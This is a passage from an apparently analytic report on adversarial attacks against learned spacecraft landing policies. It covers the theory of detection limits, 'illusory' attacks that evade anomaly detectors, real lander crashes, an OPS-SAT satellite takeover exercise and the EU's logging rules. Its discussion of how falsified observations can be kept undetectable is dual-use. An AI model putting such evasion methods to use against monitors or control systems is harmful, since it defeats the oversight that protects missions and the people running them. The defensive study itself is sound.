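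An attacker may not have to compute a new perturbation for every frame. Pan and colleagues calculated one from the first ten frames and applied it to all the later ones. The score fell to 9, almost as low as with a new perturbation for each frame. A fixed perturbation would need far less computing power on board, but it might work less well on a lander, whose view of the ground changes in scale throughout the descent.

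Later tests used more capable robots. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies* (2026) reports 620 physical experiments on two surgical subtasks, in which attacks on the visual input reduced success rates by 61% on average. Small wrong movements built up into large, unsafe ones as the robot responded to each new image. The attacks took only milliseconds per observation to compute, which is fast enough for real-time use.

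In *Beyond the Patch* (2026), researchers designed surface patterns for objects in simulation, then made the objects. These still misled a robot's policy, though slightly less successfully because of lighting, shadows and print quality. ESA attributed its detector's much larger drop in performance to similar conditions. The researchers had designed their attack to allow for varied lighting, whereas ESA had trained its detector only on digital perturbations. Detectors will probably need training on physical attacks too.

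*Your Robot Was Trained on a Lie* (2026) instead describes an attack on the simulator that exploits a mismatch between how an object looks and where the simulator registers contact. The researchers tampered with the collision shapes of simulated objects, trained policies to grasp them, and ran 360 trials on a real robot arm. The attack impaired real-world grasping for all three objects tested. A falsified terrain model might similarly mislead a landing policy, and later image checks would probably miss it because the camera images would be genuine.

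Such physical tests are still uncommon. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) lists several attacks on robot control that researchers tested only in simulators and games.

### Running a detector on board

A lander's attack detector must also finish its calculation before the next thrust command. Space processors are usually slower than those on Earth because radiation can corrupt data or damage a chip, and resistant hardware takes years to design. Nobody appears to have published a test that times a SHAP-based or LSTM detector on a flight-grade processor.

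The policy itself should run fast enough on a spacecraft's processor. *Space Processor Computation Time Analysis for Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance* (Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues, 2024) timed small controllers trained to inspect another spacecraft, using three commercial processors and one radiation-tolerant one. Each controller ran with a filter that corrects unsafe commands, and with the fastest type of filter the two together took less than 20 milliseconds. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025) reports less than 2 milliseconds for the controllers and for most versions of the filter. These controllers received at most 11 numbers as input, so a camera-based policy would take longer.

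The detector's LSTM is also small. With 64 units and three rows of 16 SHAP values as input, it needs only about 60,000 multiplications per time step. Computing the SHAP values probably takes far more. As a rough estimate, suppose the layers after the landing policy's 16 features resemble Dunlap and colleagues' networks, which have two layers of 256 units. One pass through them takes about 70,000 multiplications. With three thrust commands and 1,000 background samples, DeepSHAP needs roughly 3,000 passes, or 210 million multiplications. At a billion multiplications per second, that takes 0.2 seconds, the entire time step of Gaudet and colleagues' lander. Using 100 background samples would cut this to 0.02 seconds but make the approximation less reliable.

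Calculating SHAP values for whole images can be slow even on a ground computer. In *FastSHAP* (2021), DeepSHAP took over 0.3 seconds per image on a server with a powerful graphics processor. Memory can also be a limit. In *ShaTS* (2025), which tested detectors for industrial equipment, SHAP calculations with larger settings often needed more than the 16 gigabytes of memory on a graphics card.

Specialised chips could help. In *Exploiting temporal parallelism for LSTM Autoencoder acceleration on FPGA* (2026), Leftheriotis, Masouros and colleagues ran LSTM anomaly detectors faster on a configurable chip, a Zynq UltraScale+, than on a server's processor or graphics card. *FPGA-Based Neural Network Accelerators for Space Applications* (2025) lists spacecraft-vision projects that use the same chip family. But these results cover only the neural networks, not the SHAP calculation.

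Image processing on space-type hardware can still be slow. A network for recognising satellite parts in *Resource-constrained FPGA Design for Satellite Component Feature Extraction* (2023) took about 0.27 seconds per image, longer than a 0.2-second time step. *Onboard Marine Anomaly Detection on Φsat-2* (2026) estimates about five minutes for a 4,096 by 4,096 pixel image on hardware representative of the satellite's. That is acceptable for monitoring the sea but too slow for a one-minute descent. Wang and Aouf's coarse 24 by 24 pixel images would need far less computation, which is one of their practical advantages.

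## What theory says about the limits of detection

Even if the false alarm rate per time step is low, the chance of at least one false alarm grows over the descent and can be calculated with probability theory. Every detector's performance is also limited, because an attack that barely changes the lander's data leaves little evidence.

### False alarms over a whole descent

If a detector has a false alarm rate f per step and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n unattacked steps is

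1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

For a descent of 150 steps, close to the length inferred earlier for ESA's tests, the chance is about 78% if f = 1% and about 14% if f = 0.1%. For the chance to fall to 1%, f would have to be about 0.007%, or one step in 15,000. If f = 2%, roughly the most that Wang and Aouf's results at five grey levels allow, the chance would be 95%.

One remedy is to act only after several flags in a row. With f = 1%, the chance of false flags at three particular steps in a row is one in a million. A 150-step descent has 148 places where such a run could start, so about one descent in 7,000 would have one. With f = 5%, almost every descent would have a false flag, but only about 1.7% would have three in a row.

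The rule also delays correct alarms. If the detector flags each attacked step with probability d, independently of the others, the average wait for three flags in a row is (1 + d + d²)/d³ steps:

| Detection rate per step | Average steps to the first flag | Average steps to three in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1.0 | 3.1 |
| 90% | 1.1 | 3.7 |
| 70% | 1.4 | 6.4 |
| 50% | 2 | 14 |
| 20% | 5 | 155 |

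The wait is much longer when the detector is poor. With a decision every 0.2 seconds, the wait at 70% is about 1.3 seconds, during which a lander descending at 20 m/s falls about 26 metres. At 20%, the average wait is longer than the whole descent.

These calculations treat each step as independent, which is unrealistic. Leiva-Vélez and colleagues, writing about controller training, point out that real mission disturbances are often correlated in space and time, and that independent random draws cannot reproduce them. The same is probably true of a detector's errors, since dust on the lens that causes an error in one frame will still be there in the next.

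Suppose the detector still wrongly flags 1% of steps, but each false flag has an 80% chance of continuing into the next step. The false flags now come in clusters, so about 27% of descents have at least one, instead of 78%. But about 18% have three in a row, roughly 1,200 times as many as if the flags were independent. In the extreme case, a dirty lens triggers the detector at every step of one descent in a hundred and never in the others. The false alarm rate per step is still 1%, but waiting for more flags doesn't reduce the number of descents with a false alarm.

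Engineers need to measure false alarms per descent. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 descents without a false alarm. A simulator could run that many, but the result would only cover the kinds of dust, lighting and terrain that the simulator includes.

### When attacks are rare

Suppose attackers target one descent in 10,000, and a detector flags 99% of attacked descents and 1% of the others. In a million descents, 100 are under attack, and the detector flags 99 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 normal descents. Only 99 of its 10,098 alarms, about 1%, are correct.

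Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, does the same calculation for a medical test and then applies it to computer security. He imagines a network that produces a million log records a day, with two intrusions that each affect ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of one in 100,000 per record for two thirds of its alarms to be correct. At the same false alarm rate, a detector that caught 70% of intrusions would still have 58% of its alarms correct. Axelsson concludes that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for such a system.

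The same applies to the lander. Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% would leave the share of correct alarms at about 1%, while cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to 9%. The share also depends heavily on how common attacks are:

| Descents under attack | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 92% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
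| 1 in 10,000 | 1% |

Laboratory tests usually resemble the top row, because experimenters attack about half of the inputs. Nobody knows which row describes a real mission. There have been too few planetary landings to measure the rate of attacks, and attackers choose their targets, so an average over all missions would be a poor guide to the risk for a likely target.

Axelsson expects a security officer who receives mostly false alarms to learn to ignore the alarms. An automatic abort system would instead act on every alarm, including the false ones. If an abort means giving up the landing, a fleet of a million landers would lose 9,999 good landings to avoid 99 attacks, so with attacks this rare, the mission would be better off without the detector.

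A cheaper response changes the sum. Let b be the share of attacked landings that the response saves, and c the share of normal landings that it ruins. If all landings are equally valuable, responding to every alarm pays off when

99b > 9,999c

which means that c must be less than about a hundredth of b. Suppose a switch to a fallback controller saves 80% of attacked landings but ruins 2% of normal ones. Over the million descents, it saves about 79 landings and loses about 200. If it ruins only 0.5% of normal landings, it loses about 50, and the switch is worthwhile even though 99 alarms in 100 are false. The reliability of the fallback controller in an ordinary descent may therefore matter as much as the accuracy of the detector.

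The simplest response to a failed test is to test again. If the second test has the same error rates as the first, and its errors are independent, about half of the descents that fail both are under attack. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" as a similar middle course for responding to signals in computer networks, where acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring them all makes the detector useless. A lander can also wait for more evidence, but only for a few seconds.

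### The best that any detector can do

Loosening a detector's alarm criterion raises its detection rate and its false alarm rate together. How far apart the two can be depends on how much an attack changes the data. Call everything that the detector reads during one descent a record. Let P(r) be the probability of record r without an attack, and Q(r) its probability under attack. The total variation distance between the two distributions is

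TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(r) − Q(r)|

where the sum runs over all possible records. For example, suppose a record is a single reading that can be low, normal or high:

| Reading | Without an attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 5% |
| Normal | 80% | 70% |
| High | 10% | 25% |

The differences are 5, 10 and 15 percentage points, so the distance is half their sum, or 15 points. A detector that raises an alarm only for high readings has a detection rate of 25% and a false alarm rate of 10%, a gap of 15 points. If it also raises an alarm for low readings, the rates become 30% and 20%, and the gap shrinks to 10 points.

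No other rule does better than 15. Any detector raises an alarm for some possible records and not for others. The gap between its detection rate and its false alarm rate is largest when it raises an alarm for exactly those records that are more likely under an attack than without one. This largest gap equals the total variation distance. Choosing at random between rules doesn't help, since the resulting gap is an average of their gaps.

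For a whole descent, it is easier to start from another measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(r) · ln(P(r)/Q(r))

This is zero when the distributions are identical, and it adds up over time steps, provided that each step's share takes into account what came before. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, connects it to the detector's rates:

detection rate − false alarm rate ≤ TV(P, Q) ≤ √(KL/2)

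With a divergence of 0.001 per step, 150 steps add up to 0.15. The gap between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate can then be at most √0.075, or about 0.27. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of normal descents could therefore detect at most about 28% of attacked ones. Reaching that limit would require the whole record, which is complete only at touchdown. After 50 steps, the gap can be at most about 0.16.

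For the altimeter whose residuals have a standard deviation of 2 metres, a constant shift of about 9 centimetres gives a divergence of 0.001 per step, if the residuals are independent and normally distributed. Over 150 steps, the exact limit on the gap is then 0.22, a little below Pinsker's 0.27. With a false alarm rate of 1%, even the best possible test would detect only about 4% of such attacks.

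Even such a small shift could do harm. If the navigation filter corrects its altitude by a fifth of each residual and has no other source of altitude, its estimate would be wrong by about 2.7 metres at touchdown. A lander braking at 2 m/s² to stop 2.7 metres below the real surface would hit the ground at about 3.3 m/s, above Wang and Aouf's limit of 2 m/s. This example is pessimistic, since a real altimeter is probably more precise close to the ground. In the earlier cumulative-sum example, the residuals shift by 1 metre. A good test could detect that shift almost every time, because its distance from normal data over 150 steps is 0.998.

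Control theorists have studied this trade-off between stealth and damage for years. *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems* (2017) defines a measure of stealthiness that doesn't depend on the detection algorithm, and derives how much an attacker at each level of stealth can degrade a system's performance. For a lander, a similar analysis could give the largest touchdown error an attacker could cause without exceeding a chosen chance of detection. This limit would be more useful than another figure for a detector's accuracy, because it would also cover untried attacks.

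If the two distributions are identical, the limit is zero, and no detector that reads only those records can do better than chance. A larger network, more training examples or SHAP values wouldn't help. Even when the limit is above zero, a detector can reach it only by knowing how records look under attack, which defenders usually don't know in advance.

### Illusory attacks

In *Illusionary Attacks on Sequential Decision Makers and Countermeasures*, Franzmeyer, Henriques and colleagues (2022) apply this kind of reasoning to agents that act over time. They argue that perturbation size is a poor measure of how well an attack is hidden. A change may be invisible in every frame and still produce a sequence that doesn't follow from the agent's actions, such as a view that stays still while the agent turns. An agent with a good model of its surroundings can detect this mismatch. An illusory attack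 avoids it by making the false observations follow from one another and from the agent's actions, as genuine ones would.

A later version of the work gives a formal definition. Let ρ be the distribution of complete sequences of observations and actions without an attack, and ρ′ the distribution under attack. The attack is illusory within a limit k if

KL(ρ‖ρ′) ≤ k

and perfectly illusory if the two distributions are identical. (The paper writes ε for this limit, which has nothing to do with perturbation size.) By Pinsker's inequality, the gap between the detection and false alarm rates is at most √(k/2). Against a perfect illusory attack it is zero.

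The definition places no limit on how much the attacker changes each observation. The experiments assume an attacker who can see the true state, knows the system's dynamics and can rewrite the policy's observation at every step. The policy's weights stay fixed. The agent cannot see its reward, so it cannot use the advantage-based detector described earlier.

Franzmeyer and colleagues tested such attacks on four simulated tasks. The detector was PEDM, which had come first among eight detectors on the lunar-lander game, combined with a cumulative-sum rule. They set it to raise a false alarm in about 3% of unattacked runs. The table gives the share of runs it flagged:

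| Task | No attack | Conventional attack | Nearly illusory attack | Perfect illusory attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 3.2% | 100% | 3.6% | 3.0% |
| Pole on a cart | 3.2% | 100% | 3.7% | 3.1% |
| Running robot | 3.1% | 100% | 0% | 2.9% |
| Hopping robot | 2.8% | 95.6% | 1.6% | 3.1% |

The detector flagged perfect illusory attacks about as often as normal runs, as the theory predicts. Detectors tested only on fixed attacks can therefore seem more reliable than they are.

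The nearly illusory attacks still did serious damage, lowering the average reward from 500 to 11 for balancing the pole and from 2,595 to −241 for the running robot. Perfect illusory attacks were sometimes much less harmful. They lowered the hopping robot's reward only from 958 to 679, whereas the nearly illusory attack lowered it to −261. An attacker who wants to leave no evidence may therefore have to do less harm, at least on some tasks.

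Only the perfect attack is guaranteed to evade every detector. Franzmeyer and colleagues tuned the nearly illusory attacks to the sensitivity of this detector, so another might catch some of them. For the running robot, the detector flagged 3.1% of normal runs but none of the nearly illusory ones, which suggests that the attacked runs were slightly too regular, a difference another detector could use.

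People did no better than the automated detector. Ten graduate students watched short clips of the pendulum and the pole, and judged whether each showed the same system as an introductory video. They marked 81% of clips under the conventional attack as suspicious, but only 32% of clips under the nearly illusory attack, about the same as the 34% of unattacked clips they marked. With only ten participants and some clips just ten frames long, these results don't establish that people are unable to detect nearly illusory attacks. They still give engineers reason to doubt that they could find such attacks by watching recordings.

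Franzmeyer and colleagues recommend defending with information that the attacker cannot change, which they call realism feedback. In their example, an attacker can falsify a rescue robot's camera images but cannot reach its internal accelerometers. According to the theory, this could work because a trustworthy sensor adds measurements to the record. An attack that perfectly imitates normal camera images may still produce a combination of images and accelerations that never occurs in a normal run.

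### A lander with several sensors

A lander's policy weights are normally fixed in flight, as the theory assumes, but the attacker may not know the system as well as the theory requires. An attacker could learn most of how the lander moves from a stolen simulator, but to imitate it exactly, they would also have to match the statistics of the wind, the engines and the sensor noise. *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* compares how long an attacker must study a system before they can attack it undetectably with how long the agent needs to detect an attack. A descent lasts about a minute, so an attacker would have to do most of that learning beforehand, on the ground.

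Wang and Aouf's lander uses only a camera, so it nearly meets the assumption that the attacker controls everything the policy observes. A second sensor, such as an altimeter, would give the detector something to compare with the images.

Suppose the camera images imply an altitude that is 10 metres wrong, and the difference between the camera and an untouched altimeter normally has a standard deviation of 2 metres. A test on a single reading could detect this five-standard-deviation error about 97% of the time with a false alarm rate of 0.1%. If the images are only 1 metre wrong, a single reading is weak evidence, but after 20 independent readings the detection rate could exceed the false alarm rate by about 74 percentage points. The altimeter therefore restricts the attacker to errors that are small or brief, which a well-designed lander may be able to tolerate.

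The second sensor has to measure the quantity that the attacker has falsified. An altimeter won't reveal that the images show the lander 50 metres too far to one side, unless the terrain height differs between the true and false positions. Accelerometers respond to sideways motion, but they measure changes in velocity, so they can check a position only by starting from an earlier, genuine one. The error in that check grows quickly. With a constant acceleration error of 0.01 m/s² (an invented figure), the estimated position is off by half a metre after 10 seconds and 18 metres after a minute, which is too much to confirm that the lander is within 5 metres of its target.

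Engineers can also design the navigation filter with such attacks in mind. Dong and Teixeira (2026), in *Stealthy bias injection attack detection based on Kullback-Leibler divergence*, consider an attacker who adds a bias to some of a system's sensor readings and hides it in the noise. For a given amount of damage, they look for the filter settings that make the least detectable attack as detectable as possible, measured by KL divergence. The Kalman filter is the best choice at the moment the attack begins, whichever sensors the attacker controls. For the first step afterwards and for the long run, they need other methods to search for good settings. They tested the approach on a thermal system. The theory assumes linear behaviour and Gaussian noise, but a lander behaves nonlinearly because its mass changes and its engines have thrust limits, so the method would need adapting.

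Several sensors provide independent evidence only if an attacker can't reach them all by the same route. An altimeter and a camera measure different things, but both may send their readings through one flight computer. Malware on that computer could alter both readings while keeping them consistent, so the attacker would again control everything the detector reads.

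## What failed landings and a hacked satellite show

Researchers tested and attacked the learned landing controllers described above only in simulation. Evidence from real missions has to come from accidents in which a lander's software worked with a false or missing altitude, and from a 2023 exercise in which a security team took control of a satellite. ESA and the Japanese company ispace attribute none of their three crashes to an attacker, but the crashes show how quickly a false altitude can destroy a lander and what onboard checks do when two sources of data disagree.

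### A correct alarm on Schiaparelli

Schiaparelli was a European test lander that reached Mars on 19 October 2016 and crashed because its software calculated that it was below the ground. ESA's Inspector General, Tolker-Nielsen (2017), in *EXOMARS 2016*, reports the findings of the inquiry board he chaired. The times below follow his timeline, apart from the gyroscope entry:

| Event | Seconds after the parachute command |
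|---|---|
| Gyroscope exceeds its range | about 1 |
| Heat shield falls away | 40 |
| Radar altimeter switches on | 56 |
| Software accepts the radar despite failed checks | 83 |
| Lander releases its parachute | 86 |
| Engines start | 88 |
| Engines stop | 91 |
| Impact | 125 |

The parachute opened at about twice the speed of sound, and the lander began to swing beneath it about 2.5 times a second, turning too fast for one of its gyroscopes to measure. Aboudan, Colombatti and colleagues (2018), in *ExoMars 2016 Schiaparelli Module Trajectory and Atmospheric Profiles Reconstruction*, put the gyroscope's limit at about 187.5 degrees per second and say that it stayed saturated for one second. During that time, the navigation software treated the lander as turning steadily at the limit, when it was swinging back and forth. At that rate, the 165-degree error found by the inquiry builds up in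 about 0.9 seconds. Because of this error, the software estimated that the lander was almost upside down.

Engineers had expected the gyroscope's saturation warning to last only 15 milliseconds. In that time, the same assumption would have produced an error of about 3 degrees. Tolker-Nielsen writes that the landing would then probably have succeeded.

The attitude error became an altitude error when the radar came on. The radar measures the distance to the ground along its beam, and the software converts this into an altitude using the lander's tilt. In simplified form,

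altitude = range × cos(tilt)

The cosine of a 165-degree tilt is about −0.97, so a correct range of 4,000 metres becomes an altitude of about −3,900 metres.

The software compared the radar with the inertial measurements and correctly found that they disagreed. After the check had failed for more than five seconds, the software accepted the radar readings anyway, because the designers reasoned that the lander could not land without them. They had considered only faults in the radar, so the software did not check the attitude estimate. It combined the correct range with the wrong tilt estimate, released the parachute and stopped the engines after 3 seconds. ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* (2017) gives the planned burn as 30 seconds. The lander fell from about 3.7 kilometres and hit the ground at about 150 m/s.

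Schiaparelli therefore already carried a kind of residual test, and the test worked. But the lander had no way to tell which of the two sources was wrong, even though it was receiving radar echoes from the ground and so couldn't have been pointing its radar at the sky. The inquiry recommends simple checks of this kind, such as checking that the altitude isn't negative and hasn't dropped from 3.7 kilometres to below zero in one second. The board also thought the software could have worked out the lander's tilt from the radar and might still have landed it.

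Such checks would stop a crude attack as well as an accident, but not the attack in the earlier example, which makes a lander's altitude appear 50 metres too high. That false altitude is positive, changes smoothly and fits the expected timeline, so it would pass the checks.

A detector trained on normal motion might have raised an alarm during the parachute swings, about 55 seconds before the radar came on. But the alarm would have been partly due to an error in the simulator, whose parachute did not pulse open and shut as real ones do at supersonic speed. The inquiry concluded that this pulsing alone could explain the fast rotation, and NASA's wind-tunnel tests and flights had already shown that such violent motion was to be expected. A detector trained on the project's simulations could have flagged the same motion in a successful landing.

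The inquiry's criticism of the simulations also applies to learned controllers. The project had relied on Monte Carlo analysis, which simulates many descents under randomly varied conditions. Tolker-Nielsen warns that the results become meaningless if any underlying model is not realistic enough, and calls for a deliberate search for worst cases as well. Leiva-Vélez and colleagues' adversary is one way to run that search. On Schiaparelli's simulator, it might have found a dangerous parachute angle, but it could not have found the pulsing because the model did not include it.

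### A false alarm on Hakuto-R

ispace's first lunar lander, Hakuto-R Mission 1, crashed in April 2023 after its software rejected an altimeter that was working. According to ispace (2023), the lander was on its way to the landing site when it crossed a cliff about 3 kilometres high, which formed the rim of a crater. The ground dropped away, so the measured altitude rose sharply. Mehta, in *Moon Monday #129*, identifies the crater as Atlas and the sensor as a laser range finder, and says that its readings were correct.

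The gap between the new reading and the software's own estimate was larger than the software was designed to accept, so it treated the sensor as faulty and ignored the measured altitude from then on. The lander slowed to less than 1 m/s, as planned, but when its estimated altitude reached zero, it was actually about 5 kilometres up. It kept descending slowly until it ran out of fuel, then fell.

The cliff accounts for only about 3 of those 5 kilometres. ispace does not explain the rest in its statement, but the altitude estimate would probably drift once the altimeter stopped correcting it.

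The filter was meant to protect the lander from a broken altimeter. In attack-detection terms, it raised a false alarm, and the automatic response destroyed the lander. The earlier calculation included such losses as normal landings ruined by the response, and here one of the simplest tests available caused one.

A different threshold would not have solved the problem, because the predicted altitude did not account for the cliff. If the altitude residual normally had a standard deviation of 50 metres (an invented figure), a jump of 3,000 metres would be 60 standard deviations, and a threshold loose enough to accept it would let through almost any fault. A cumulative-sum test would also have raised the alarm.

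ispace traces this back to a planning decision. It changed the landing site after the critical design review of February 2021, and its later simulations did not adequately represent the terrain along the new route. A stored terrain map could have predicted the jump, but only if the lander knew its horizontal position well. With a position error of 500 metres and a sideways speed of 100 m/s (also invented), the jump would come up to five seconds early or late. The test would have to tolerate a gap of 3 kilometres for those five seconds.

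Another remedy is to start using a rejected sensor again when its readings are consistent with one another. If a lander descends at 50 m/s over level ground and measures its altitude every 0.2 seconds, genuine readings fall by about 10 metres each time, even if they are all 3,000 metres above the software's estimate. A broken sensor would be unlikely to produce that pattern, so after a few seconds the software could treat its own estimate as wrong.

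This rule would probably have saved Hakuto-R, but it would also help an attacker. Someone who adds 3,000 metres to every altimeter reading produces the same pattern, and the software would eventually accept the false altitude. The software can't distinguish the two cases using only the altimeter and its own prediction. It could if it had a third source, such as a camera that measures how large known craters appear.

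Time was also short, because a lander uses fuel even when it descends at constant speed. Near the Moon's surface, cancelling gravity takes 1.62 m/s of velocity change every second. A fall from rest at 5 kilometres takes about 79 seconds and ends at about 127 m/s, so a landing from that height needs at least 127 m/s of braking. Descending very slowly at that altitude for 79 seconds uses the same amount. ispace's statement does not say how much fuel remained, but even a correct alarm would have been useless if it had come a minute or two late.

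When Schiaparelli and Hakuto-R crashed, the altimeter was right and the lander's own estimate was wrong in both cases. Schiaparelli's software was forced to use the altimeter's readings, while Hakuto-R's software rejected them. A fixed rule for responding to alarms, whether it was to trust the altimeter or to trust the estimate, would not have worked.

### An altimeter that started too late

ispace's second lander, Resilience, crashed in June 2025. ispace (2025) blames the laser range finder, which was late in delivering valid measurements, so that the lander could not slow down enough. The company found no fault in the guidance software, the propulsion or the power supply. ispace's *External Review Task Force Report* (2026) repeats that diagnosis. The company had set up the task force in case its own engineers had overlooked something.

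The press reported figures that ispace's 2025 statement leaves out. The range finder should have started working at an altitude of about 2 miles (3.2 kilometres), according to Sookdeo (2025). Seradata's *Hakuto-R M2 ‘Resilience’ crashes on Moon after laser rangefinder fault* says the first measurement came less than 900 metres above the surface, when the lander was descending at 66 m/s. Payload's *ispace blames faulty hardware for failed lunar landing* puts the last telemetry at an altitude of 193 metres and a speed of 42 m/s.

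These figures allow a rough check, assuming that the lander moved straight down. To stop exactly at the surface, it had to slow down by v²/2h:

| Height | Speed | Deceleration needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3,200 m (if the range finder had worked) | 66 m/s (assumed) | 0.7 m/s² |
| 900 m | 66 m/s | 2.4 m/s² |
| 193 m | 42 m/s | 4.6 m/s² |

Between the last two points, the lander decelerated at only about 1.8 m/s² on average. This was too weak, so the deceleration it needed kept rising. At the same rate, it would have hit the ground at about 33 m/s.

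This fault would have been easy to detect, because the altimeter returned no valid readings. But detecting it would not have supplied the missing altitude. A fallback controller would have needed another way to measure height, or an instruction to brake early and use more fuel. An attacker who blocked the altimeter's data could cause the same crash without falsifying any readings, and a better detector would not prevent it.

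The investigation also shows how hard it is to tell the causes of a sensor failure apart. ispace ruled out an installation error and an abnormal attitude, which left the possibility that the range finder had deteriorated in flight or had never performed as well as expected. *Private Japanese moon lander crashed due to laser errors, ispace says* lists unexpected reflectivity of the lunar surface among the other possible factors. ispace's engineers had 18 days and all the telemetry that reached Earth, while an onboard detector would have had seconds to determine whether the altimeter was giving no readings because of a weak laser, dark ground or an attack.

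### Taking control of a satellite

The accidents show what false data can do to a lander, but not how an attacker would introduce it. A 2023 exercise on OPS-SAT, a small ESA satellite for testing risky new software, provides some evidence. A team from the technology company Thales took control of the satellite in the exercise, which ESA had helped to devise. ESA (2023) says that the team uploaded software that looked harmless but contained a weakness, and later used that weakness to reach a part of the system normally closed to experimenters. The team then replaced a camera image and turned the satellite away from its intended direction.

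Thales adds that its four researchers could also hide chosen areas in the satellite's images, and that they concealed their activities "to avoid detection by ESA". But ESA knew in advance what would happen, rehearsed it on an identical copy of the satellite and kept control throughout. Neither account describes a detector being used against the team, so the exercise doesn't provide a detection rate. It does show that a program on board can alter images and take steps to hide its activity.

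The team also had unusual advantages. ESA gave it detailed information about the satellite and let it practise on the ground copy. OPS-SAT is also the only ESA satellite on which outside teams may run their own software. ESA has since closed the route the team used. A planetary lander would probably be much harder to reach this way, though it too may carry software from several suppliers.

The altered images are less relevant to landing than they first appear, because Thales describes them as part of the data sent back to Earth. Changing images on their way to the ground deceives the people who look at them, but an attack on a camera-guided lander has to change them before the policy receives them. Neither ESA nor Thales says that OPS-SAT steered by these images, and nothing in the exercise resembled Wang and Aouf's frame-by-frame perturbations.

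The team turned the satellite through its control system and didn't need to fool a controller with false images. This is much what Thummala and colleagues would expect from an attacker with command access.

ESA recovered OPS-SAT by returning its software to an earlier, safe version and clearing the memory that the team had used. A satellite pointing the wrong way can usually wait for such a repair, but Schiaparelli hit the ground 34 seconds after its engines stopped, long before anyone on Earth could have responded. This difference also limits how far results from learned controllers in orbit apply to landing, because a free-flying robot or satellite that turns the wrong way may get a second chance, and its operators may have time to find out what happened.

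### A learned policy in the same accidents

Replacing the guidance software with a learned policy would not necessarily have changed any of these outcomes. On Schiaparelli, separate program logic decided when to release the parachute and when to stop the engines, so a policy that only sets thrust could not have prevented either action. A policy like that of Gaudet and colleagues, which works from the navigation system's estimate, would have received an altitude of nearly minus 4 kilometres if it had stayed in control. Its training includes no such altitudes, so its thrust command would have been hard to predict.

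Wang and Aouf's policies use only camera images, so a false altitude could not mislead them directly, but a real lander would need some estimate of its altitude to switch from one policy to the next at the right time. With Hakuto-R's false altitude of zero, the lander would have switched to the policy for the last 30 metres while it was 5 kilometres up. Each pixel of its camera image would have covered about 210 metres of ground, whereas that policy was trained only on images in which a pixel covered 1.3 metres or less.

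The crashes also don't show how often onboard checks do more harm than good. Agencies and companies publish detailed investigations when a lander crashes, but a filter that saves a landing by rejecting a faulty reading may get only a line in an engineering report. ispace lost its Hakuto-R lander because of a filter, but that doesn't justify flying without one.

Accidents and attacks also differ in ways that could make either harder to detect. Schiaparelli's attitude error was enormous and produced an impossible altitude, whereas an attacker would try to keep the numbers plausible. An attacker could also choose the most damaging moment to interfere. If a lander permanently ignores its altimeter after one large jump, an attacker who knew this could make the lander stop using it by falsifying the reading only briefly.

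Researchers could test some detectors on data from an actual crash. ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation makes progress* reports that simulations clearly reproduced the lander's behaviour when engineers gave the control system the same erroneous information. Aboudan and colleagues reconstructed the descent from live telemetry, which includes rotation rates recorded ten times a second and almost 400 radar samples. They say the data will be in ESA's public archive. A team with a residual test or a learned model of normal motion could run it on this data and measure when it first raises an alarm. This telemetry contains no camera images, so it couldn't be used to test a detector like Wang and Aouf's.

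## Why a security review needs more than an audit log

Investigators worked out why Schiaparelli and Hakuto-R crashed by studying data from the landers. A lander with a learned policy could keep a similar record, called an audit log, of what the policy observed and commanded, and when. Engineers could use the log to reconstruct a failure, rerun the policy on the same observations and correct the next version. The log is weaker evidence about an attack, because an attacker who can falsify what the policy receives may also be able to falsify what the lander records.

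### Rules on logging

The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people recognise when a system has become a risk or changed substantially, and monitor it in use. The article lists minimum contents, such as the times of each use and the input that led to a match, only for remote biometric identification. It lists none for a controller, and it doesn't require signatures or any other protection against tampering.

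The Act covers attacks separately from logging, so a system that meets only the logging requirement does not meet the Act's security requirements. Article 15, available in full on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to poisoned training data, tampered models and adversarial examples. It also requires developers to declare the system's accuracy in its instructions.

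Both articles apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. Neither date is likely to matter for a lander. The law firm VdA points out that the Act doesn't expressly mention the space sector or list space systems as critical infrastructure. The Act also has exceptions for defence and scientific research, so a research lander may fall outside both articles.

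The proposed EU Space Act, which is not yet law, would apply directly to space operators. The European Commission's original proposal, in the text the Council of the EU published, would require operators to monitor continuously for anomalies and incidents. According to WH Partners' *One Small Step For The EU Space Act* (2026), the European Parliament's industry committee approved its own version on 19 November 2026 by 72 votes to one. The committee also voted to open negotiations with the member states, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs back EU ‘Space Act’ as orbital congestion doubles in three years*.

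### One log entry

A log entry for one time step of Wang and Aouf's lander might look like this. The thrust values are invented, and the sizes assume one byte for each colour value and four bytes for every other number.

| Field | Contents | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Step 87 | 4 bytes |
| Observation | Two colour images of 24 by 24 pixels | 3,456 bytes |
| Features | 16 numbers | 64 bytes |
| Command | 310 N east, 0 N north, 2,400 N up | 12 bytes |

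An investigator can check this entry by running the stored images through the same policy. If the policy again produces the 16 features and a thrust of 310 N to the east, the entry is consistent.

Now suppose that a program on the lander altered the images, and that the genuine ones would have led to only 20 N to the east. What the investigator finds depends on where the program made the change:

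| Where the program altered the images | Images in the log | Eastward thrust in the log | Eastward thrust on replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | Genuine | 20 N | 20 N |
| Before the computer stored them | Altered | 310 N | 310 N |
| Between storage and the policy | Genuine | 310 N | 20 N |

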